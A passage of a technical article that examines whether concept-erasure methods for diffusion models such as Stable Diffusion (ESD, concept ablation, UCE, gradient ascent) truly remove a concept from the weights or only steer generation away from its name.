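# Does concept erasure destroy what a diffusion model knows, or only steer it away?

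## How diffusion models generate a named concept, and what erasure changes

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that generates a picture from a written description (the prompt) by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images from the web, and the models can then imitate much of what those collections contain, including the styles of living artists. Concept erasure means editing a trained model so that it no longer generates one chosen concept, called the target concept. A concept here is any visual category with a name, such as churches, a particular famous cat, or the style of Van Gogh.

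After a successful edit, a prompt that names the target concept produces a picture of something else. Researchers disagree about whether the edit removes the concept from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or leaves it there and only steers generation away from it whenever the prompt names it. Much of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion, a model whose code and weights are public.

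### From noise to picture

Training runs in the opposite direction from generation. It takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$. In the notation of Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the noisy image at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so the image is almost clean at early steps and only noise at the last step. The network receives the noisy image, the step number $t$ and the caption $c$, and estimates the noise that was added. This estimate is the noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights.

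Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image. An encoder shrinks the picture to a smaller array of numbers, the latent $z$. Noising and denoising happen in that latent space, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, describe the model as three networks: a text encoder, the decoder, and between them the U-Net, which does the denoising and which most erasure methods edit. Training adjusts the U-Net to reduce the denoising loss, the squared error of the noise prediction:

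$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z_t,c,t,\epsilon}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\|_2^2\right]$$

Anyone with the weights can also compute this loss for a single image by averaging over many noise samples and noise levels. The loss is low when the network restores that image well, and computing it does not require generating anything.

The noise prediction has a second meaning, which the erasure literature uses constantly. For one known clean latent $z_0$, the noisy latent $z_t$ follows a Gaussian distribution centred on $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0$ with variance $1-\alpha_t$, and the gradient of its log density works out to $-\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. Many different clean latents could have led to the same $z_t$, though, and under a squared error the network's best output is the average of all the noises that might have produced it. Averaging the gradients in the same way gives the gradient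 of the log probability of $z_t$ itself, a quantity known as the score. So, up to the quality of training,

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) \approx -\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{z_t}\log p(z_t\mid c)$$

The negative of the noise prediction points towards images that are more probable under the model. Changing the noise prediction therefore changes which images the model is likely to produce, so someone editing the model can turn a goal such as making pictures of churches rarer into a target for the noise prediction.

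To generate a picture, the sampler starts with pure noise, removes a little of the noise the model predicts, feeds the result back into the model and repeats. Kumari and colleagues used 50 of these steps in their evaluations.

### How a word steers the picture

Developers train the same network with captions and with the caption left out, so one set of weights supplies two predictions. The conditional prediction $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$ takes the prompt into account. The unconditional prediction $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$, which in practice comes from an empty prompt, reflects images in general. Samplers combine them through classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes:

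$$\tilde\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, at $s=1$ the formula returns the plain conditional prediction, and users normally set $s$ well above 1.

Bayes' rule shows what the bracket contains. The score of $p(z_t\mid c)$ minus the score of $p(z_t)$ equals the gradient of $\log p(c\mid z_t)$, which measures how well the half-finished picture fits the caption. The technique gets its name from this: the two predictions together act as a classifier that nobody trained separately. Guided sampling thus follows the gradient of

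$$\log p(z_t) + s\,\log p(c\mid z_t)$$

An edit could make churches disappear by changing either term. It could lower $p(z_t)$ for pictures of churches, so that the model rarely produces one whatever the prompt. Or it could leave $p(z_t)$ alone and change $p(c\mid z_t)$, so that the word "church" no longer steers the sampler towards churches. At a guidance scale of $s=7$, a small change in the conditional prediction shifts the guided prediction by seven times as much, so a modest edit to the weights can greatly change what the prompt produces.

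The words themselves enter through the cross-attention layers of the U-Net. Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, a model that scores how well images and texts match, and it turns each piece of the prompt into a vector $c_i$, the text embedding. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, set out the next steps. Each cross-attention layer multiplies the embedding by two matrices to obtain a key, $k_i = W_k c_i$, and a value, $v_i = W_v c_i$. The unfinished image supplies a query $q$ for each of its regions. Comparing queries with keys gives an attention map, which sets how much each region draws on each word, and the layer's output is the values weighted by that map:

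$$\mathcal{O} \propto \mathrm{softmax}(q\,k^{T})\,v$$

*Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation* (2023) notes that the maps closely follow the layout of the picture. In a prompt for a cat on a roof, the region that becomes the cat should draw mostly on the value for "cat".

Cross-attention is only part of what generates the cat. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues compared what different layers contributed to two similar pictures of cars generated from different prompts. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car's features when the prompt contained the word "car". The self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, contributed to those features with or without the word. Editing only $W_k$ and $W_v$ leaves the self-attention weights unchanged. The question is how much of the concept those layers carry without cross-attention.

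### Why developers edit a finished model

The obvious alternative to erasure is to delete the unwanted images from the training data and train again. The developers of Stable Diffusion did this for version 2.0, filtering explicit images out of a five-billion-image dataset, and Gandikota and colleagues report that this took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues also cite earlier work in which removing one kind of undesired content exposed another, introduced new biases or left some of the content behind. Kumari and colleagues believe that every creator should be able to opt out of a model at any time, and no developer can afford to retrain for each request. Filtering the model's output takes little compute, but users can switch the filter off where the code is public.

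In principle, editing the weights avoids both problems. Three early methods from 2023 recur throughout the dispute. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) fine-tunes the U-Net until its noise prediction for the target concept's name points away from the concept. Concept ablation (Kumari et al.) fine-tunes the model until its prediction for a prompt naming the target concept, such as "Grumpy Cat", matches its prediction for a prompt naming a substitute, or anchor concept, such as "cat". UCE (Unified Concept Editing) solves directly, without gradient training, for new matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ that give the target concept's name the keys and values of another concept.

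Concept ablation takes about five minutes to erase a concept, and UCE takes less than one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists successors that handle 100 or even 1,000 edits at once, but the early methods are still used. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses UCE as a baseline, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds its method on UCE's equation.

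### What success looks like from outside

Before concept ablation, the prompt "painting of olive trees in the style of Van Gogh" produces swirling brushwork, and afterward it produces an ordinary painting of olive trees. When Grumpy Cat is ablated, a prompt for Grumpy Cat produces some other cat. The new images have no obvious defects, and prompts about other things should work as before.

Researchers measure the effect of erasure on generated images. Kumari and colleagues generated 200 images each for the target concept, the anchor concept and the neighbouring concepts, and used CLIP to test whether each image for the target prompt looked more like the target or the anchor. For objects such as the French horn, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues generated 500 images per class from the edited model and counted how often an image classifier still recognised the object. They also tested whether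 erasure damaged the model's other output. After UCE had erased 100 artists, the CLIP score for agreement between prompt and image on ordinary captions was 30.08, against 31.32 for the original model, and FID, a measure of image quality on which lower is better, was 15.09 against 14.49. After 500 artists, the model performed much worse, with a CLIP score of 21.06 and an FID of 72.40. Up to about 100 erasures, the edited model therefore seems to work normally except that it doesn't draw the erased concepts.

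All these numbers describe what comes out when the concept's name goes in. They say little about why it comes out.

### Two explanations for one picture

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) named the competing explanations guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. Under avoidance, the edit redirects sampling to another concept when the prompt names the target. The model can still represent the target, and an input that gets around the redirection may bring it back. Under destruction, the edit lowers the model's unconditional probability for images of the target while the guidance mechanism keeps working, so those images become improbable under any input. In the guidance formula, avoidance changes $\log p(c\mid z_t)$ and destruction changes $\log p(z_t)$. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) frames the same choice as one between eliminating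 a capacity and suppressing it conditionally.

The picture a model draws in place of an erased concept doesn't show whether the model has lost the concept or is steering around it. If an edited model draws a clean picture of a meadow for the prompt "church", we can't conclude that it has forgotten what churches look like. We also can't conclude that it is steering on the grounds that a model without the concept would produce a mess. Neither conclusion follows, because an unedited model also draws a clean picture for a word that means nothing to it.

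In the guidance formula, the unconditional prediction alone leads from noise to a coherent image. A meaningless prompt only adds an arbitrary push, and no step returns an error.

Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied the effect in Midjourney, a commercial generator. They found that strings of random characters often produce what they call default images, pictures that recur across unrelated prompts. Because they considered such strings unrealistic, they ran 130 prompts that were more plausible, including invented names, garbled words such as "tractoajrte", and Finnish and Tagalog vocabulary. From the 520 resulting images they picked out ten recurring pictures. One is a polished portrait of a woman with a bird where her hat should be, and a viewer who saw only that picture would have no reason to suspect that the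 prompt had failed.

Midjourney's internals are not public, so the result does not automatically apply to the models that erasure researchers edit, but Stable Diffusion seems to behave similarly. *Kiki or Bouba?* (2023) describes an experiment in which Stable Diffusion generated pictures from made-up words. The pictures were regular enough that scores computed from them could separate two classes of invented word. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) fed Stable Diffusion text embeddings that lay between those of two unrelated nouns, such as "armour" and "spider". Of the 116 pairs they mixed half and half, 62% gave at least two images out of ten that showed both concepts. The U-Net will turn a vector that corresponds to no actual word into a picture of something. An edited model will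 therefore probably still produce a presentable picture for "church", whatever keys and values the edit leaves attached to the word.

The other words in a prompt also make it harder to tell whether a concept was destroyed or redirected. Simonen and colleagues compare the known concepts in a prompt to magnets that overshadow the unknown ones. If the comparison holds for Stable Diffusion, a model that had never encountered Van Gogh would turn "painting of olive trees in the style of Van Gogh" into an ordinary painting of olive trees, because the other words would still have their usual effect. Concept ablation trains the edited model to produce exactly that. For Grumpy Cat, the two results would be even closer, since the name contains the anchor, "cat". A model with no trace of the animal and a model that retains everything about it but redirects the name to "cat" could give the same picture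 for the same prompt. They would differ only on inputs that reach the concept without its name, such as a photograph of Grumpy Cat with the middle of the face masked out for the model to fill in.

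## What ESD, concept ablation and UCE are trained to do

The training objectives are more informative than the finished pictures because each is an explicit formula for what the developers changed. We can tell from it which of the model's predictions are constrained, on which noisy images, and through which weights.

All three methods constrain what the model does when the prompt names the target concept. Lu and colleagues use "destruction" to mean a fall in the unconditional probability of the target's images, which is their probability when the prompt is empty. None of the three methods has a term that lowers this probability. In the formulas below, $\theta^*$ is the original weights, $\theta$ is the weights being edited, $c$ is the name of the target concept and $a$ is the name of the anchor.

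### ESD: a derivation about all images, a loss about one prompt

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues start with the distribution of images that they want the edited model to have:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The numerator is the probability of image $x$ under the original model. The denominator measures how well the image fits the concept's name, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose two images are equally probable under the original model, and its implicit classifier gives one a fit of 0.9 to "church" and the other a fit of 0.01. With $\eta=1$ the second image becomes 90 times as probable as the first, and with $\eta=2$ it becomes 8,100 times as probable. The left-hand side doesn't include a prompt, so the formula describes destroying the concept by making churches rare in general.

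Taking logarithms and gradients, and replacing $P(c\mid x)$ by $P(x\mid c)P(c)/P(x)$, gives

$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x) = \nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\left[\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c) - \nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)\right]$$

Rewriting these scores as noise predictions at every noise level (an approximation that classifier-free guidance also makes) turns the right-hand side into the negatively guided target:

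$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right]$$

ESD subtracts the term in brackets, the concept direction, which is the difference that the word makes to the prediction. Gandikota and colleagues amplified this difference tenfold, passed it through the decoder, and found that the result showed the patterns of the style or object the word names.

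The left-hand side changes at this point. The derivation is about $P_\theta(x)$, so the matching prediction is the unconditional one, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$. The loss trains a different prediction, the one for the concept's name:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right]\Big)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

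Gandikota and colleagues make the substitution without comment. They say that the edit guides the conditional prediction away from the concept, and also that it minimizes the probability of generating images that fit the concept's label. Only the first description follows from the loss. Papers still use both descriptions, as *FlowErase-RL* (2026) does in its account of ESD.

The substitution matters a lot. Read as a score, the training target belongs to this distribution:

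$$p_\theta(x\mid c) \propto \frac{p_{\theta^*}(x)}{p_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The same fraction now defines the target for a particular prompt. Given "church", the edited model should produce the original model's general range of images, but with fewer churches. If the unconditional distribution is unchanged, Bayes' rule gives the edited model's implicit classifier as $p_\theta(c\mid x)\propto p_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{-\eta}$, so the more an image looks like a church, the worse it now fits the prompt "church". The prompt therefore steers the model away from churches, which Lu and colleagues call avoidance.

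### One number through the guidance formula

Take a single coordinate of the noise prediction. Suppose that the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for "church", so the concept direction is 0.3. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the sampler uses

$$0.2 + 7.5 \times (0.5 - 0.2) = 2.45$$

With $\eta=1$, ESD trains the prediction for "church" towards $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$. The user's sampler is the same as before and now computes

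$$0.2 + 7.5 \times (-0.1 - 0.2) = -2.05$$

The weight edit changed one prediction by 0.6, and guidance amplified that to a shift of 4.5. The calculation assumes that the edit leaves the unconditional prediction at 0.2, though nothing in the loss keeps it there.

Anyone with the unedited model can get $-2.05$ by setting the guidance scale to $-7.5$. A negative prompt does nearly the same thing by replacing the empty prompt in the guidance formula. With "church" as the negative prompt and an empty main prompt, the original model gives $0.5 + 7.5\times(0.2-0.5) = -1.75$, and at a scale of 8.5 it gives $-2.05$. ESD therefore builds the effect of negative prompting into the weights, where users can't turn it off in a settings menu. This is the kind of permanence Gandikota and colleagues mean when they contrast ESD with methods that act only during sampling.

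ESD, which stores negative guidance in the model's weights, suppressed artists' styles more than negative prompting did in the ESD paper's user study. Thirteen participants looked at five real works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another image was by the same artist. The artist's real works averaged 3.85 and Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21. Negative prompting lowered the imitations' average to 2.22, and ESD-x, the cross-attention version of ESD, lowered it to 1.12. Part of the gap between the two methods may arise because the main prompt in the negative-prompt baseline presumably still named the artist, so the two prompts had opposing effects, whereas ESD changes how the model responds to the name.

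### Which images and which weights ESD uses

ESD trains without photographs. At each training step, the model being edited partly denoises random noise for the prompt $c$. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in the result, with and without the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with one image per step. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) keeps $\eta=1$ for ESD-x but trains for 200 steps at ten times the learning rate.

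The training samples come from the model being edited, so they change as the edit takes hold. At first, the partly denoised images are on their way to becoming churches. Later, the same prompt produces something else, and the training compares predictions on partly denoised images of that instead. Much of the training may therefore not constrain how the edited model denoises a clear photograph of a church.

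To erase a single artwork, Gandikota and colleagues start with a real image. They add noise to the artwork itself and otherwise run the same algorithm. Erasing *Starry Night* this way had little effect on Van Gogh's style in general.

ESD has two variants: ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net. The UCE paper swaps these definitions in one passage and gives them correctly in another. When the target was Van Gogh, ESD-x removed his style when the prompt named him and hardly affected other artists' styles, while ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from images in many other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for concepts that should disappear whatever the prompt.

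"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" also uses ESD-u to erase ten object classes, one per model. On average, a classifier recognised the target class in 78.2% of images before the edit and 12.6% after it. Churches fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the edit removed crosses but left the building standing. With parachutes it tended to remove the ribs. Average accuracy on the other nine classes dropped from 78.2% to 63.2%, and erasing the French horn lowered it to 49.4%. In a separate experiment with a target unrelated to the ten classes, strengthening the edit by raising $\eta$ from 1 to 3 to 10 removed the target in 83%, 88% and 92% of cases and cut accuracy on the objects by 7%, 14% and 34%.

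### Concept ablation: the target's name on the anchor's images

Kumari and colleagues want the model's distribution for "Grumpy Cat" to match the original distribution for "cat", and they measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are the same:

$$\min_\theta\; D_{KL}\left(p_{\theta^*}(x_{0\ldots T}\mid a)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(x_{0\ldots T}\mid c)\right)$$

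Here $x_{0\ldots T}$ is the whole path from pure noise to finished picture. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm of the ratio becomes a sum over steps. Each denoising step is a Gaussian with a fixed variance and a mean that depends linearly on the noise prediction. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is proportional to the squared distance between their means. What remains is a squared difference between noise predictions:

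$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_{\theta^*}(x_t\mid a)}\left[w_t\left\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,a,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

The factor $w_t$ weights the noise levels. The subscript of the expectation specifies which images the training uses. A KL divergence averages over its first distribution, which here belongs to the anchor, so the noisy images show ordinary cats. The edited model learns to denoise a partly denoised picture of a cat in the same way whether the prompt says "cat" or "Grumpy Cat". The loss barely constrains what the model does with a partly denoised picture that already has Grumpy Cat's face, except at high noise levels, where different cats look much alike.

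In practice, Kumari and colleagues generate the anchor images once and add noise to them, so they don't have to sample at every training step. They also save memory by taking the reference prediction from the network being edited, with its gradient blocked, instead of keeping a second copy. This works as long as the prediction for "cat" barely changes during training. For Grumpy Cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts containing the word "cat", generated 1,000 images from them, and then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts.

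That is the model-based form. The noise-based form skips the reference prediction. It pairs a random cat picture with the caption "photo of Grumpy Cat" and trains with the ordinary denoising loss. The two forms have nearly the same ideal solution. The noise-based loss is lowest when the model predicts the average noise that could have produced a given noisy cat picture, and the original model's prediction for "cat" already approximates that average. The model-based form trains on this prediction directly, while the noise-based form has to estimate the average from one noise sample at a time. This probably explains why the model-based form converged faster. The published samples used 100 training steps for it and 200 for the noise-based form. The model-based form also did better on Nemo and R2D2, and Kumari and colleagues used it for everything else.

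Concept ablation adds an ordinary denoising loss on the anchor images with the anchor prompts. Without this loss, erasing "Grumpy Cat" could also change how the model draws other cats, since the name contains the word "cat".

With the KL divergence reversed, an approximate version of the objective makes the same two predictions agree on noisy pictures of the target. This version did slightly better than the standard one on styles and worse on specific characters and animals. It also removed some famous paintings that the standard version had missed. After the standard edit against Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced the painting, and Kumari and colleagues had to ablate the title separately. Even the reverse version trains only the prediction for the target's name, because the gradient through the reference prediction is blocked and the loss leaves out the empty prompt.

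### Why Kumari and colleagues rejected loss maximization

A more direct way to make a model worse at Grumpy Cat is to train it to fail on pictures of Grumpy Cat. Kumari and colleagues tried this as a baseline. They generated images $x^*$ of the target and minimized

$$\max\left(1-\mathcal{L}(x^*,c),\,0\right) + \lambda\|\theta-\theta^*\|_2$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the denoising loss. The first term pushes the loss up until it reaches 1, which is roughly the loss of a network that always predicts zero noise, because the noise has variance 1. The second term keeps the weights near their old values.

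With longer training, this baseline began to generate noisy images. It also damaged related concepts more than concept ablation did. After an edit to remove R2D2, for example, its pictures of the similar robot BB8 differed more from the original model's. A high loss doesn't specify what the network should predict instead, since infinitely many wrong predictions give the same high loss, and a sampler that subtracts the wrong noise leaves noise in the picture. Concept ablation avoids this because the anchor gives the network a specific prediction to match.

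Of the objectives in these papers, loss maximization comes closest to aiming at destruction, because it trains the model to denoise images of the target badly. Later methods based on gradient ascent and task vectors return to this idea. In the form that Kumari and colleagues tested, though, the loss depends on the caption $c$, so a network can bring the first term to zero by failing on pictures of Grumpy Cat only when the caption names Grumpy Cat.

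### UCE: new keys and values for one embedding

UCE uses no noisy images and trains no noise prediction. Its objective applies directly to $W_k$ and $W_v$. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues choose a list $E$ of embeddings to edit and a list $P$ to preserve, and look for the matrix $W$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\left\|Wc_i - W^{\mathrm{old}}a_i\right\|_2^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\left\|Wc_j - W^{\mathrm{old}}c_j\right\|_2^2$$

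The first sum gives each target the output that its anchor used to have; to erase the artist Kelly McKernan, the anchor might be "art". The second sum keeps the outputs of the preserved concepts. The whole expression is quadratic in $W$, so setting its derivative to zero gives a linear equation with the solution

$$W = \left(\sum_{c_i\in E} W^{\mathrm{old}}a_ic_i^T + \sum_{c_j\in P}W^{\mathrm{old}}c_jc_j^T\right)\left(\sum_{c_i\in E}c_ic_i^T + \sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^T\right)^{-1}$$

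The inverse exists only if the embeddings span the whole embedding space, and each one adds at most one dimension. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add a preservation term along every coordinate axis, scaled by a constant $\lambda$. This adds $\lambda I$ to the matrix being inverted and pulls $W$ towards its old value in every direction. They solve the same problem separately for $W_k$ and $W_v$.

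With one target $c$, one anchor $a$ and no preserved concepts beyond the axes, the solution simplifies to

$$W = W^{\mathrm{old}} + \frac{W^{\mathrm{old}}(a-c)\,c^T}{\|c\|^2+\lambda}$$

In this version, the edit shifts the keys and values of any other embedding $x$ in proportion to $c^Tx$, its overlap with the target's embedding $c$, so an embedding perpendicular to $c$ keeps exactly its old keys and values. The target's keys and values move a fraction $\|c\|^2/(\|c\|^2+\lambda)$ of the way to the anchor's. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* uses $\lambda=0.5$, which would move them two thirds of the way if $c$ has length 1, and nearly all the way if $c$ is much longer.

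A toy layer with three-dimensional embeddings and two-dimensional outputs makes this concrete. Let "church" be $(1,0,0)$ and let "meadow", the anchor, be $(0,0,1)$. The third embedding, $u=(0,1,0)$, needn't correspond to any word. Let

$$W^{\mathrm{old}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

"Church" and $u$ both give $(1,0)$, and "meadow" gives $(0,1)$. Now edit "church" and preserve the other two. The three embeddings are perpendicular and of length 1, so the matrix to invert is the identity, and the solution is

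$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

"Church" now gives $(0,1)$, the same output as "meadow", and both sums in the objective are zero. The embedding $u$ still gives $(1,0)$, the old output for "church". Every layer after this one has its old weights, so the U-Net can still draw whatever it used to draw on receiving $(1,0)$. A mixture such as $0.6$ times "church" plus $0.8$ times $u$ used to give $(1.4,0)$ and now gives $(0.8,0.6)$, which is still closer to the old output for "church" than to the output for "meadow".

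In the real model, an embedding would have to imitate "church" in many layers at once, and the algebra doesn't guarantee that such an embedding exists. Recovery tests check whether people can find one. The overlap between real embeddings is easier to confirm. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists, they had to put at least 500 others on a preservation list to keep artists who were neither erased nor on that list almost unchanged.

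UCE outperformed ESD-u on the object classes, although it edits only how the model treats the text and leaves the self-attention layers unchanged. ESD-u edits layers that help to draw an object even when the prompt doesn't mention it. After UCE's edits, the classifier recognised the erased class in 2.6% of images on average, against 12.6% for ESD-u, and accuracy on the other classes stayed at 79.8%. Recognition of churches fell to 8.4%. But the test prompts all named the erased class, and UCE's objective is to change what that name does.

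### A model that changes only at the name

| Method | What it trains | Training target | Noisy images | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | prediction for $c$ | original unconditional prediction minus $\eta$ times the concept direction | samples for $c$ from the model under edit | cross-attention |
| ESD-u | prediction for $c$ | same as ESD-x | same as ESD-x | U-Net without cross-attention |
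| Concept ablation, model-based | prediction for $c$ | prediction for $a$ | generated anchor images | cross-attention, word embedding or whole U-Net |
| Concept ablation, noise-based | prediction for $c$ | the noise added to the image | generated anchor images | same as model-based |
| Loss maximization | prediction for $c$ | a denoising loss of at least 1 | generated target images | same as model-based |
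| UCE | keys and values for $c$ | keys and values for $a$ | none | $W_k$ and $W_v$ |

An edited model would have zero ESD loss and zero model-based ablation loss if it returned the training target in the table for prompts that name the target concept and matched the original model on every other prompt, including the empty one. The extra loss term on the anchor would be no higher than before the edit, because the prediction for "cat" would not have changed. UCE can't produce exactly this model, because a linear map that moves one vector also moves everything that overlaps with it, but the three-vector example comes as close as a linear map can.

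With an empty prompt, this model denoises a photograph of a church as well as the original does, and it assigns every picture the same $p(z_t)$ as the original. A model can therefore score perfectly on any of these objectives by only avoiding the concept, without losing any knowledge of it.

A model could also score perfectly on the ESD or concept ablation loss after its knowledge of the concept was destroyed. Neither loss includes the empty prompt, so the unconditional probability of churches or of Grumpy Cat could collapse without raising the loss. UCE leaves much less room for this. It changes only $W_k$ and $W_v$, so the unconditional prediction can move only if the keys and values of the empty prompt move. If the empty prompt's embeddings are on the preservation list and the constraints don't conflict, the unconditional prediction stays exactly as it was, and destruction in the sense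 of Lu and colleagues is impossible.

One of Kumari and colleagues' variants comes close to the imaginary model, though perhaps no setting of the U-Net's weights changes the response to one prompt and nothing else. They ran the ablation objective three times, on the cross-attention matrices, on the whole U-Net, and on the text embedding alone. The embedding version leaves every U-Net weight unchanged, so the U-Net returns the same prediction as before for any input vector. On prompts with the correct name, this version did as well as the cross-attention version or better, but small spelling mistakes in the name brought the target back. A model can therefore do well on the objective, and on the standard test, without any change to the part that generates the image.

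Edits to the U-Net also affect prompts that word the concept differently. The cross-attention version of concept ablation still suppressed concepts when their names were misspelled. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues tested ESD-x with five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady". They erased each paraphrase in turn, then generated 100 images from prompts that named the Eiffel Tower directly. The tower appeared in 79 of the original model's images and, on average, in 38 after the edits. They take this as evidence that the edit responds to meaning and doesn't overfit to particular words. We would also expect this result if the edit's effect fades with distance from the edited embedding, as the UCE formula shows explicitly. Such an edit affects more prompts, but it still steers the model around the concept.

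### Later objectives have the same gap

Many later methods keep the basic form. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier methods as generally mapping the unwanted concept to a fixed generic one, such as a neutral concept or an empty prompt. It instead chooses a separate destination for each concept, because a fixed one does needless damage to other concepts. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes the family as a single objective with two terms. The first makes the edited model's behaviour on the target match the original model's behaviour on the anchor, and the second keeps its behaviour on all other concepts the same. The imaginary model satisfies both terms perfectly. If "all other concepts" includes the empty prompt, the second term also penalizes destruction.

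The choice of anchor affects how much real edits differ from this ideal. Zhang and colleagues kept the erasure algorithm and its settings the same and tried five kinds of anchor on ten targets. Anchors that overlapped with the target suppressed it least. Unrelated anchors suppressed it well but did the most damage to other concepts, both near and far from the target. The objective had the same form each time, so the differences in results come from the shared weights and from how far the edit has to move the target.

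Hong, Lee and Woo (2023), in *All but One*, go further and deliberately rule out destruction. The same weights produce the conditional and unconditional predictions, so training one can shift the other, and they regard any such shift as damage to the model. Their loss changes only the guidance term, which depends on the prompt, and penalizes any change in the unconditional prediction. If the method works perfectly, the model keeps its original $p(z_t)$ and only the meaning of one phrase changes. This is the outcome Hong and colleagues want, and Lu and colleagues would call it avoidance.

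### ESD-u puts the argument under strain

If any of the early methods destroys a concept as a side effect, it is most likely ESD-u. It leaves cross-attention unchanged, so the word "church" still produces its old keys and values, and the trained layers have to respond to them differently. Those layers process every picture, whatever the prompt. A network that changed only when it received the text signal for "church" would still minimize the ESD loss, but the trained layers no longer contain an obvious switch for the word. Early in training, the prompt "church" and a half-formed picture of a church always occur together, so a network can lower the loss equally well by reacting to the word or by getting worse at drawing churches. The loss doesn't favour the first solution, and the second may be easier to reach through weights that have no direct access to the text.

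ESD-u removed Van Gogh's manner from pictures in other artists' styles, even when the prompts never mentioned him. An edit confined to his name couldn't do that, so the argument from the imaginary model predicts ESD-u's behaviour badly, although it describes the objective correctly.

Spillover to other classes doesn't show that the erased concept was destroyed. Across the ten object edits, erasing one class lowered accuracy on the other nine by about 15 percentage points on average, which looks more like general damage to the network than the loss of one concept. After "church" was erased, more than half of the pictures generated for that prompt still showed a church. All these measurements used prompts that named the erased class, another class or another artist. Gandikota and colleagues didn't measure how well an ESD-u model denoises a photograph of a church when the prompt is empty, and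 the loss does not constrain this.

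## The view that erasure removes the concept from the weights

Gandikota and colleagues introduced ESD in 2023. They claimed in the abstract that the method removes concepts permanently and "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", and in the introduction that this makes the edited weights safe to distribute. The claim is fair when ESD is compared with filters and sampling tricks. It did not hold up as a claim about what the weights still contain, because later researchers brought erased concepts back from edited models, often just by searching for an input other than the concept's name.

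The view can still be held in a weaker form, in which removal depends on the method and comes in degrees. ESD-x and UCE edit the layers through which the prompt influences the image, so their failures may show only that those layers are the wrong place to edit. A procedure that makes the model worse at generating the images themselves should remove much more of the concept. Lu and colleagues lean toward this view, placing gradient ascent and task vectors nearer to destruction and ESD and UCE nearer to avoidance, though they warn that the division is not absolute. In their tests, gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO best resisted searches for prompts that recover the concept.

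### Making the model worse at the images

Gradient ascent is the bluntest of these procedures. Ordinary training changes the weights so that the denoising loss on an image goes down. Gradient ascent takes images of the target, $x^*$, and moves the weights the other way, with a step size $\delta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \delta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}(x^*)$$

This training makes the model worse at restoring pictures of churches, which generally makes such pictures less probable under the model. If the caption is empty during training, the loss is the unconditional one, and the objective contains no name to which the edit could be tied. If the caption is "church", the network can satisfy the objective by failing only on that caption, which is the same loophole as in Kumari and colleagues' loss maximization.

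A squared error also has no maximum, so gradient ascent on it never converges. Someone has to decide when to stop, and the longer it runs, the more it can damage weights the model uses to generate other images.

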